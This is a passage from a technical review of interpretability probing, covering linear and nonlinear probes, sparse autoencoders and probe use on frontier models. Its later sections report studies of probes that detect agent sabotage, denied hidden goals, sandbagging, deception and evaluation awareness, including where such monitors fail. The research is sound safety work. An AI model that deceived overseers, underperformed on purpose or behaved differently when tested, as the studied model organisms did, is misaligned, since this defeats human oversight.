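In a third test, Lu and colleagues asked a model factual questions in other languages. They measured how much its activation for the English version of each question overlapped with a set of directions typical of the target language. When the overlap was higher, the model again made more errors in that language. The main exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may represent facts directly in Chinese rather than combining an English-like fact with a language.

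The evidence from the language models is correlational. Two steps with similar activation vectors may also be similar in meaning, and the similar meaning may be why the model confuses them. The results also provide little evidence about probes, since a probe might still decode both concepts correctly from an activation that the model then uses incorrectly.

The angle between two directions is also an incomplete measure of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply it by two other quantities:

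effective interference = overlap × how often both features are active × average product of their values when both are.

Two features with a large overlap have no effective interference if they never occur together. Effective interference is a better measure than overlap for describing a familiar dataset. But it is always zero for a combination that the data do not contain, so only the overlap can be used to estimate how much the features would interfere.

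Their analysis also suggests why new combinations could be especially risky. They showed that in a simple SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode, training pushes the directions of features apart only if the features occur together. If language models learn their directions in a similar way, a new combination may bring together two directions that training never pushed apart.

### Images with new combinations

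In vision, researchers can generate images of any combination, so they can run the kind of test that is missing for natural language. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 networks to name two properties of an image, such as the colour and shape of an object, and withheld some pairs of values from training. When each property had three values and each value was shown with two of its three possible partners, the networks were nearly perfect on the familiar pairs. On new pairs, accuracy fell by 3% to 17% for some properties but much further for others, including 78% for handwritten digits. Training on four times as many images of the same pairs did not solve the problem, but using more values and more pairs helped.

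Networks trained on 25% to 75% of the pairs classified the properties in new pairs with 60% to 80% accuracy. But linear probes trained on the same activations, with examples of *all* pairs, were 100% accurate. The properties were therefore linearly readable from the activations, but the networks' own linear output classifiers had learned boundaries that often failed for new pairs.

Only networks trained on more than 75% of the pairs came close to the additive model, with a sum of one vector per property explaining more than 80% of the variance in their activations. Most of them were also more than 90% accurate on new pairs. When the additive model holds exactly, we can work out the activation for a missing pair from the others:

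blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle.

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the vectors for the values are sufficiently independent, then training on each value with two values of the other concept is enough to learn a linear classifier that works on every pair. The training pairs must also form one connected chain, linked by shared values. If red and blue occurred only with circles and squares, and green only with stars and triangles, a classifier could tell red from green by shape alone.

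A year later, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what activations must be like for linear probes to transfer reliably. They required probes trained on any suitable subset of combinations to work on all combinations, and to assign the same probabilities whichever subset was used. For properties with two values and standard probe training, they proved that the activations must then be additive, and that the direction of change for each property must be perpendicular to the directions for the others.

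The earlier directions for "cat", (1, 0), and "happy", (0.6, 0.8), show why the angle matters. Suppose we train a probe for "cat" on texts with neither feature, with only "cat" and with both. With enough training steps, standard training approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which here classifies a text as "cat" when the first entry of its activation exceeds 0.5. A happy text without a cat has a first entry of 0.6, so the probe wrongly classifies it as "cat". If the directions were perpendicular, the first entry would be 0 and the probe would classify the text correctly.

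This example has two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. A perfect linear probe exists, with weights (1, −0.75), but training on this data does not produce it. A failure on new combinations therefore does not prove that a network stores its features in superposition. Superposition makes such failures harder to avoid, because the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. But the theorem assumes that every combination of properties can occur, while superposition relies on most features being absent most of the time.

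Existing vision models only partly meet the two conditions. Uselis and colleagues measured both conditions in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, after restricting the activations to the directions that their probes used. A sum of one vector per property explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different properties had an average overlap of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. They then trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested the probes on others. Probes were more accurate on new combinations when the model was closer to the additive structure. The models stayed fixed, so the probes made the errors, but partly because of how the models arranged their features.

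A nonlinear decoder can still fail on new combinations. In the 2025 study, Uselis and colleagues also trained small nonlinear networks on the activations of fixed CLIP and DINO models. These networks did better than one trained from scratch, but they still made errors on new combinations. They improved as the training set covered more combinations. Like a linear probe, a nonlinear decoder can learn to rely on features that occurred together by chance in its training data.

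## Nonlinear readouts and what successful decoding proves

Multi-layer probes can fail on new combinations too, but on familiar data they sometimes decode features that linear probes miss. In Othello-GPT, a multi-layer probe could tell black discs from white, which a linear probe largely could not. The argument for linear probes is that a multi-layer probe may compute a concept itself, from information that the network stores but never combines.

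### What a stronger probe gives up

Suppose that a language model reads "37 × 48" and stores the two numbers. A large enough probe could learn to multiply, and it would then output 1,776 whether or not the model ever computes the product. The general argument has four steps:

1. A linear probe can fail on a concept that the activation fully determines, such as an exclusive-or.
2. A wider decoder class that includes the linear probes can recover everything they can and more, given enough training data.
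3. If different inputs always produce different activations, an unrestricted decoder can recover anything that follows from the input, including things the network never worked out.
4. So the more a decoder can compute, the less its success reveals about the network.

A linear probe's failure to decode a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. If a very expressive probe can decode it, that is also only weak evidence that the network computed the concept.

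Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that step 3 holds for BERT, an early transformer. They ignore rounding, so there is a continuum of possible vectors but only countably many sentences, and two sentences will almost never share an activation. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

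Pimentel and colleagues conclude, against the usual advice, that if probing means measuring information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. Any probe gives a lower bound on the information an activation contains about a label. If the label has 2 bits of uncertainty and the probe's predictions leave 0.5 bits, the activation must contain at least 1.5 bits about the label, and a better probe can only raise that estimate. However, the measurement no longer distinguishes what the network has computed from what it has merely copied. They accept this limitation, and they doubt that probing for linguistic properties is well grounded at all.

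### Random labels as a control

The other response is to limit the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is limited enough. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it from the same activations. With 45 part-of-speech tags, "dog" might always get tag 12 and "ran" tag 31. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

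Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. The control for that task gave each word a random rule, which was to point to itself, to the first word or to the last. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
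| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head | Bilinear (linear in each word's activation) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Per 1,000 words, the large nonlinear probe gets one more real tag right than the linear probe does, and 216 more random ones, so the extra real tag could easily come from memorization. For heads, the nonlinear probe gained almost five points on the real task, but we can't tell from selectivity whether ELMo stores heads nonlinearly or the probe did some of the parsing.

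The control measures what the probe could memorize, not what it did memorize when trained on real labels, so a selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that ELMo contributes only 4.5 of the 97.3 points. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat low selectivity as inconclusive.

Accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations, because a probe can memorize a word's label only if it can identify the word from them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points less than on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels can still be recoverable from the representation, so success on them may not be due to the probe itself.

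A good control therefore has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position equally informative but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so they were using information beyond position.

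In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) evaluated probes by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. The message is long if the probe has to memorize the labels, even if it ends up accurate. They report that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

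### Information that a given decoder can use

Pimentel and colleagues called for a more formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. For a decoder class V, label y and activation h,

usable information = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

H_V(y | h) is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in V can achieve from h, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the decoder gives to the correct label. H_V(y) is the same quantity when the decoder doesn't see h. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues estimate.

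The exclusive-or of two independent features, each present half the time, has 1 bit of uncertainty. If a layer stores only the two features, the best linear probe trained on cross-entropy outputs 50% for every input, so the information usable by linear probes is 0 bits. A small multi-layer probe can use the full bit. If the next layer represents the exclusive-or along its own direction, linear probes can use the full bit there too.

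The total information stayed at 1 bit, but computation can create *usable* information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message determines the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. For linear regression with a fixed noise level, their measure of usable information reduces to R² times the label's variance, up to a constant factor. The d/n limit on average R² in superposition therefore applies to the information linear decoders can use, and the activations may contain much more.

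This replaces "does the activation contain the concept?" with a question that has an answer for each decoder class, though the dilemma remains. The right class depends on the purpose. Someone asking what the next layer can read in one step should choose linear functions, perhaps with a ReLU. Someone building a detector can use any decoder that works on new data, whichever part of the system does the computing.

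A wider class of decoders can in principle use at least as much information as a narrower one, but a researcher has to find the best decoder from limited data. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error is small when the class is simple enough for the number of examples. With too few examples, a trained multi-layer probe may do worse than a linear one, even on activations where the best possible multi-layer decoder would do better.

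### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared the two kinds of probe on the same activations in 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and in six languages. In separate tasks, the probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its *lexeme*, the dictionary word behind it ("walk" for "walked").

Nonlinear probes decoded inflection little better than linear ones. In English, linear probes were about 90% to 100% accurate at every layer, and probes with a hidden layer of 64 units followed the same pattern. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. Linear probes for the lexeme started at 80% to 100% accuracy, which fell with depth, most steeply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Nonlinear probes did slightly better at most depths, but selectivity was close to zero for both kinds.

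Li and Subramani take the low selectivity to mean that lexeme probes relied mostly on surface correlations. The control makes that hard to judge because it gives each word form a random class, so the probe must learn the label for "walked" separately from every other form's. Predicting the lexeme of "walked" is almost the same task, since the form usually determines the answer and the label is otherwise arbitrary. Selectivity would therefore be near zero even if the model represented every lexeme perfectly. Inflection is different because thousands of plural nouns share one label, so a probe can use what they have in common instead of learning each form's label separately.

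They also subtracted the linear probe's selectivity from the multi-layer probe's. The difference was negative on average for both tasks, and they concluded that the extra capacity captures spurious correlations. A ceiling on accuracy can also make the difference negative. Suppose a linear probe scores 96% on real labels and 46% on random ones, and a multi-layer probe scores 97% and 55%. The multi-layer probe is better at the real task, but its selectivity is 8 points lower because the real task left little room for improvement.

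The accuracies themselves are more informative, although the probes differed in more than nonlinearity, since the linear probe used squared error and the multi-layer probe used a softmax. The accuracies support using linear probes for inflection in every layer. They give weaker support to the claim that word identity becomes "increasingly non-linear" with depth, because the multi-layer probes also lost accuracy in the later layers.

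Nonlinear probes sometimes do much better than linear ones, usually for a recognizable reason. The Othello probes needed nonlinearity because black and white are exclusive-ors of what the network stores. *One axis and two features* describes a small text classifier that packed two independent features onto one direction, one in the sign of the projection and the other in its size. If the projections are −3, −1, 1 and 3, a threshold at zero reads the first feature, but no threshold separates −3 and 3 from −1 and 1. Squaring the projections gives 9 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so a threshold can then separate them. A researcher who finds such a pattern can add only this squaring step to a linear probe, which leaves the probe far less able to compute the concept by itself than a general multi-layer probe.

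### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 113 yes-or-no tasks such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The team trained five kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), regression on the main directions of variance, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and networks with one to three hidden layers. With up to 1,024 training examples, logistic regression most often had the best test score. This is good evidence for using linear probes as a practical default, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain, because small training sets lower the accuracy of flexible probes most.

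Kantamneni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SAEs would help. For each task, they ran the activations through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear classifier to those features. An SAE's encoder includes a threshold, so the whole readout is nonlinear, but they did not train the encoder on the task's labels, so it could not learn the task.

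They then imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding SAE probes to the options changed which method was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. This agrees with the text-classification tests described earlier, where SAE codes had no advantage over raw activations.

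SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. It did not activate on the French phrase, so the problem was the feature, not the classifier that used it.

One apparent success of SAE probes depended on the baseline. Using only the last token's activation, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised that to 19.6%, but the plain probes still used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the plain probes a learned way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. They ran this test on 60 datasets, so that drop amounts to only about half a dozen wins.

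One result favoured SAEs. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote by three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote better than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. SAE features also showed that AI-written texts in another dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. The researchers later used logistic regression to find both dataset problems too.

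None of this shows that SAE features are the wrong description of the model. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the *true* features might improve probes only a little, since a linear probe can already fit any linear combination of neurons to the labels.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Separately, even a perfect sparse dictionary might not be the true description of what a model represents. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that activations can contain structure that the model doesn't use. Its authors don't consider the argument decisive. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, also constructed an example in which linear probes can read a direction for every feature, but no dictionary gets all the features right.

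A model could have 1,000 animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", whose directions all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. Directions for 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace, so each animal's direction is a weighted sum of attribute directions. Some of the model's circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies.

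Linear probes can recover both an animal's identity and its size. Two random directions in 50 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√50, or 0.14, so a probe for "elephant" outputs 1 for an elephant and usually something near zero for another animal.

In a version with two attributes, size is (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1) and "bear" is (0.6, 0.8). A text about a bear has the activation (0.6, 0.8), from which the model's circuits read bear = 1, size = 0.6 and furriness = 0.8. If a dictionary contains all three directions and uses those values as coefficients, its reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), twice the true activation.

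| Dictionary's account of the activation | Bear | Size | Furriness | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values that the circuits read | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | (1.2, 1.6), wrong |
| Animals only | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Attributes only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Sparse coding selects the second row because its values have the smallest sum. That row gives size a value of zero, even though a circuit is reading 0.6. In the full example, each circuit that reads size has up to a thousand small connections if everything is described in terms of animals, and each circuit about elephants has fifty if everything is described in terms of attributes.

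Critics of the example reply that such a model has no real concept of an elephant. It can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes, so "elephant" is only a name for a common combination. Bushnaq answers that the combination is special because particular circuits read it, and that someone who ignores it will struggle to recognize those circuits. This seems right if the aim is to explain the model's computation, though the critics have a point if the aim is the shortest description of the activations. The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq is guessing that real models often work this way. It does show that additive representation, with one value per feature in a single sum, is a stronger assumption than linear readability, which is all a linear probe needs.

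### Six claims about a feature

Whether a feature can be read, whether it belongs in a dictionary and whether the model uses it are different questions. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, and place successful probes near the lower end. The last three columns apply their definitions to each kind of evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
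| 1. Encoded | Some decoder does better with h than a stated baseline does without it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if swapping activations transfers the feature |
| 2. Accessible | A stated decoder class recovers the value to a stated accuracy | Yes, for linear decoders | Yes, for its own class | No |
| 3. Identified | The feature's own direction is known, up to sign and scale | No | No | Not by itself |
| 4. Substitutable | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces h | No | No | Yes |
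| 5. Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | No | No | Yes, if it tests the route |
| 6. Mechanistically explained | The account predicts effects that nobody used to build it | No | No | Only with such new predictions |

A nonlinear probe therefore can't establish a stronger claim than a linear one can. It can establish the first claim in cases where a linear probe fails, but it supports a weaker version of the second, since a decoder from a wider class may do more of the computation itself.

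An excellent linear probe may point in a different direction from its feature to cancel interference, as the "cat" probe did with "happy", so decoding a feature well doesn't identify its direction. In the animal example, the activations alone don't determine whether the animals or the attributes belong in the dictionary.

Researchers need not establish the levels in order. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found evidence of causal use before anyone had identified "mine" and "theirs", by using a nonlinear probe to edit Othello-GPT's activations and change its moves. Replacing activations with a reconstruction can likewise preserve a model's behaviour even if the reconstruction works by a different mechanism.

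Some experiments that look like interventions don't reach the fifth level. Li and Subramani added a vector v to a word's activation to turn, say, a past tense into an "-ing" form, and then asked their linear classifier whether the inflection had changed. For a linear score, the edit has a predictable effect:

w·(h + λv) = w·h + λ(w·v).

If w·v is positive, a large enough λ raises the score past any threshold, regardless of what the model would do with the edited activation. They acknowledge that they measured the classifier's response, not the model's output.

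Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from a course on interpretability, recommends running both a probe and an intervention and comparing the results. If the probe succeeds and the intervention has no effect, the tutorial concludes that the information is present but unused, though the intervention may instead have changed the wrong direction or left a second copy of the feature intact.

In the reverse case, a linear probe scores at chance but an intervention changes the relevant behaviour. This result would expose a concept the probe missed. Bau Lab interprets it to mean that the model uses the information in a form linear probes can't extract. That conclusion requires a narrow intervention, because replacing a whole activation vector transfers everything in it. If swapping only a small subspace changes only the behaviour in question, and linear probes on that subspace still fail, their failure is not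 evidence that the concept is absent.

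## What probe results on frontier models support

Google uses activation probes in its deployed Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes only have to classify new prompts correctly, which is the kind of task probes have done best on.

### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. The test sets deliberately differed from the training data. Some contained harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and some contained prompts of about 900,000 tokens that included whole code repositories alongside the request.

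A prompt has one activation vector per token, so every probe needs a rule for *pooling*, which means turning many token scores into one. The standard linear probe averages them. A variant keeps the linear scores but takes the highest value of a moving average. An attention probe first passes each activation through a small multi-layer network and then learns how much weight to give each token. The researchers' own "rolling attention" probe does this within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. These are the error rates, in percent:

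| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
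| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The 99% failure on long attacks comes from pooling. Suppose a perfect boundary gives each token of a harmful request a score of +5 and every other token −1. In a prompt with 100 tokens of each kind, the average is +2 and the probe flags it. With 900,000 more tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. The second row confirms this, because the same kind of linear probe with a different pooling rule misses only 1.7%. The attention probe has nonlinear layers but still misses 88%.

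Taking the highest score across tokens makes false positives more likely on long prompts. If errors at different tokens are independent, a probe that flags at most 1% of harmless 900,000-token prompts can let only about one token in 90 million cross the threshold. Interference from other features could produce such rare high scores, but so could a code comment that discusses an attack, and the error rates don't distinguish the two causes.

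Better pooling and more varied training data each solved most of the problem. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. A rolling attention probe trained only on short prompts had a miss rate of 3.0%.

A linear boundary could explain part of the gap on short attacks, where the linear probe missed 13.7% and rolling attention missed 8.6%. But the two probes also pool differently, and the main results don't include a multi-layer probe with plain averaging, which would have isolated the effect of the boundary. The linear probe may also have been poorly trained. On public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of only 0.814, which they attribute to a training setup tuned for much larger probes. Ordinary logistic regression had reached 0.944 in the earlier study by Kantamneni and colleagues.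 Training the linear probe that well would close about four fifths of its gap to the best probes, which reached 0.975.

"A request for help with an attack" is also a combined concept, because it involves both a security topic and harmful intent. The averaging probe flagged 11.4% of harmless security questions, compared with 1.05% of ordinary prompts. This difference is consistent with the narrow margin of a conjunction, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same questions, so they are hard for a full language model too.

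The researchers also combined probes with language models in a *cascade*, which accepts the probe's answer when its score is clearly high or low and sends the cases in between to the language model. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, and some cascades beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The researchers picked these cascade settings from the test results, and most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

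### Sabotage and unspoken deception

Probes have also done well at detecting misbehaviour by the model itself. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model makes but believes to be false. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself shows whether the last reply is false. In many, the assistant answers a question, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no.

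The probes were tested on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each action, a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" was inserted, and the probe's score for one reply was subtracted from its score for the other. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions and not its reasoning. The gap was wider at a low false-alarm rate. With 1% of harmless steps flagged, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model.

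Subtracting the two scores makes a linear probe's success more informative. Suppose that the activation after a reply is the sum of a part from the context, c, and a part from the reply, r. Then the difference between the scores is

w·(c + r_No) − w·(c + r_Yes) = w·(r_No − r_Yes).

The context cancels, and so does all its interference. But the difference is now the same whatever the agent did, so the probe should score at chance. The reason is that a reply is false when exactly one of "the agent did it" and "the reply is yes" holds, which is an exclusive-or. A linear probe that beats chance here needs a model that combines the reply with the facts. (This assumes that the scores are weighted sums. If they are probabilities, some of the context can leak through.)

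Linear probes beat chance by a wide margin, and on most of the larger models their AUC was within 0.05 of the best probe's. The models therefore appear to compute whether the reply is false and to store the result in a form a linear probe can read, much as Llama-2-13B stored the exclusive-or of speaker and negation.

The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89, the multi-layer probes 0.94, and two designs that read many tokens and layers together 0.98. The linear and multi-layer probes read the same token, so the increase from 0.89 to 0.94 could come from the shape of the decision boundary. The increase to 0.98 could come from information spread over several tokens, or from more capacity to learn from a large training set. Superposition could explain the first increase, but so could a feature stored nonlinearly, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

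Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. They used eight *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have a known trait. Each had a hidden goal that it denied, and a model without that goal could honestly give the same denial. The probes' AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last, which had learned to underperform in mathematics.

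An earlier team had found probes ineffective on seven of these models. That null result was due to the probes or their training data, since the models did contain the information. But the probes also added little to a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie. That method reached a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

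The AUC of 0.63 could mean that the probe missed a belief or that the model had no such belief. When the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour in the context, the AUC rose to 0.93. They argue, partly from a separate method for interpreting activations, that the model did not believe it had the goal until it saw the example. The rise is also consistent with the model already holding the belief but representing it too weakly for the probe to detect.

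Another model steered users toward a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt called them enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The 2% counts as a failure only if the model still "has" the goal while talking to a free user, and better probes would not settle whether it does.

### One probe for every kind of deception

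Probes with narrower training data transfer less well. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example paired a statement with a system prompt that asked for either honesty or deception, and the probe had to tell which prompt the model had received. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers:

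| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pair of prompts | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen by its test score | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper limit, because picking the highest of many test scores favours probes that did well by chance, but some of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception. The probe for the matching kind ranked in the top three on eight of these datasets, compared with three expected by chance.

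Linear separability within a dataset was not the problem. Linear probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Superposition did not keep linear probes from separating these honest and deceptive answers, and neither did the complexity of the concept. (High scores within a dataset may still rest on its quirks, so they don't prove that each probe found deception.)

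A single linear probe could still detect every kind of deception. Detecting "any of these 16 kinds" is a logical OR, which a hyperplane can compute if each kind has its own direction. But the training examples have to cover all the kinds, because only examples of a kind train the probe to put weight on its direction.

The most direct evidence is for spurious correlation. The standard prompts tell the model to "pretend" to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the resulting probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave a truthful answer that hurt the company. The standard probe classified the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified it as honest.

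Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react when the model departs from what its role calls for. That would help explain an AUC of 0.374 on one dataset, where the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probe may have learned a mixed direction like the one that reversed truth probes on statements with "not". To test this, researchers would need both honest and deceptive answers in roles that call for honesty, and both in roles that call for lying.

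### Which directions transfer

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a failed probe that was worth keeping. They trained linear probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets. Two concerned an AI trader that had used inside information, and the third concerned *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. They then described each activation by its 100 *principal components*, the directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, and tried probes on selected components. These are the AUCs:

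| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | Little room to improve | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | Little room to improve | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

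The performance loss on the sandbagging data has two parts. The first, from 0.869 to 0.606, cannot be due to a limit of linear readout, because a linear probe on the same activations does better when trained on the right data. Even a probe trained only on role-playing avoids most of this loss if it uses about 14 well-chosen components. The full probe evidently put weight on features that correlate with deception in role-playing but not elsewhere, which is ordinary spurious correlation.

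The cause of the second part, from a perfect 1 down to 0.869, is unclear. It could be superposition, a nonlinear concept, wrong labels or the restriction to 100 components. The experiment has no multi-layer probe for comparison.

Choosing components with target labels requires examples of the behaviour that the monitor is meant to detect. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate how well the component would generalize. Using the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap on the first dataset but only 25% on sandbagging. The descriptions are also unconfirmed, because the researchers did not remove components from the running model to see what changed.

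### Probes in system cards

Developers also cite internal readouts in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. Several of the readouts Anthropic cited in 2026 concern *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that a situation is a test. This matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass safety tests and still behave badly in use.

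The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an intervention on evaluation awareness, one of the subjects of Anthropic's alignment assessment. According to the commentary *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, researchers found directions that represent awareness of a test, and misaligned behaviour increased when they suppressed them. This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, which probe accuracy alone can't show. The evidence is stronger if controls show that suppressing unrelated directions of the same size has less effect.

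Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, makes a claim about frequency. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, gives these rates for turns in behavioural audits:

| Evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| In the model's words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

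The last two rows allow a rough check on the readouts. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and going by these labels, the internal signs were clear in only about a quarter of those. If the readouts miss silent awareness as often, the 6.5% figure is much too low. It could also be too high if the readouts respond to the style of test prompts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

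The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 goes further and claims that awareness affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's definition, which covers cases where the model privately regards the situation as a test and this influences a choice of some importance. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little information on how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

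### A probe for changing behaviour because of a test

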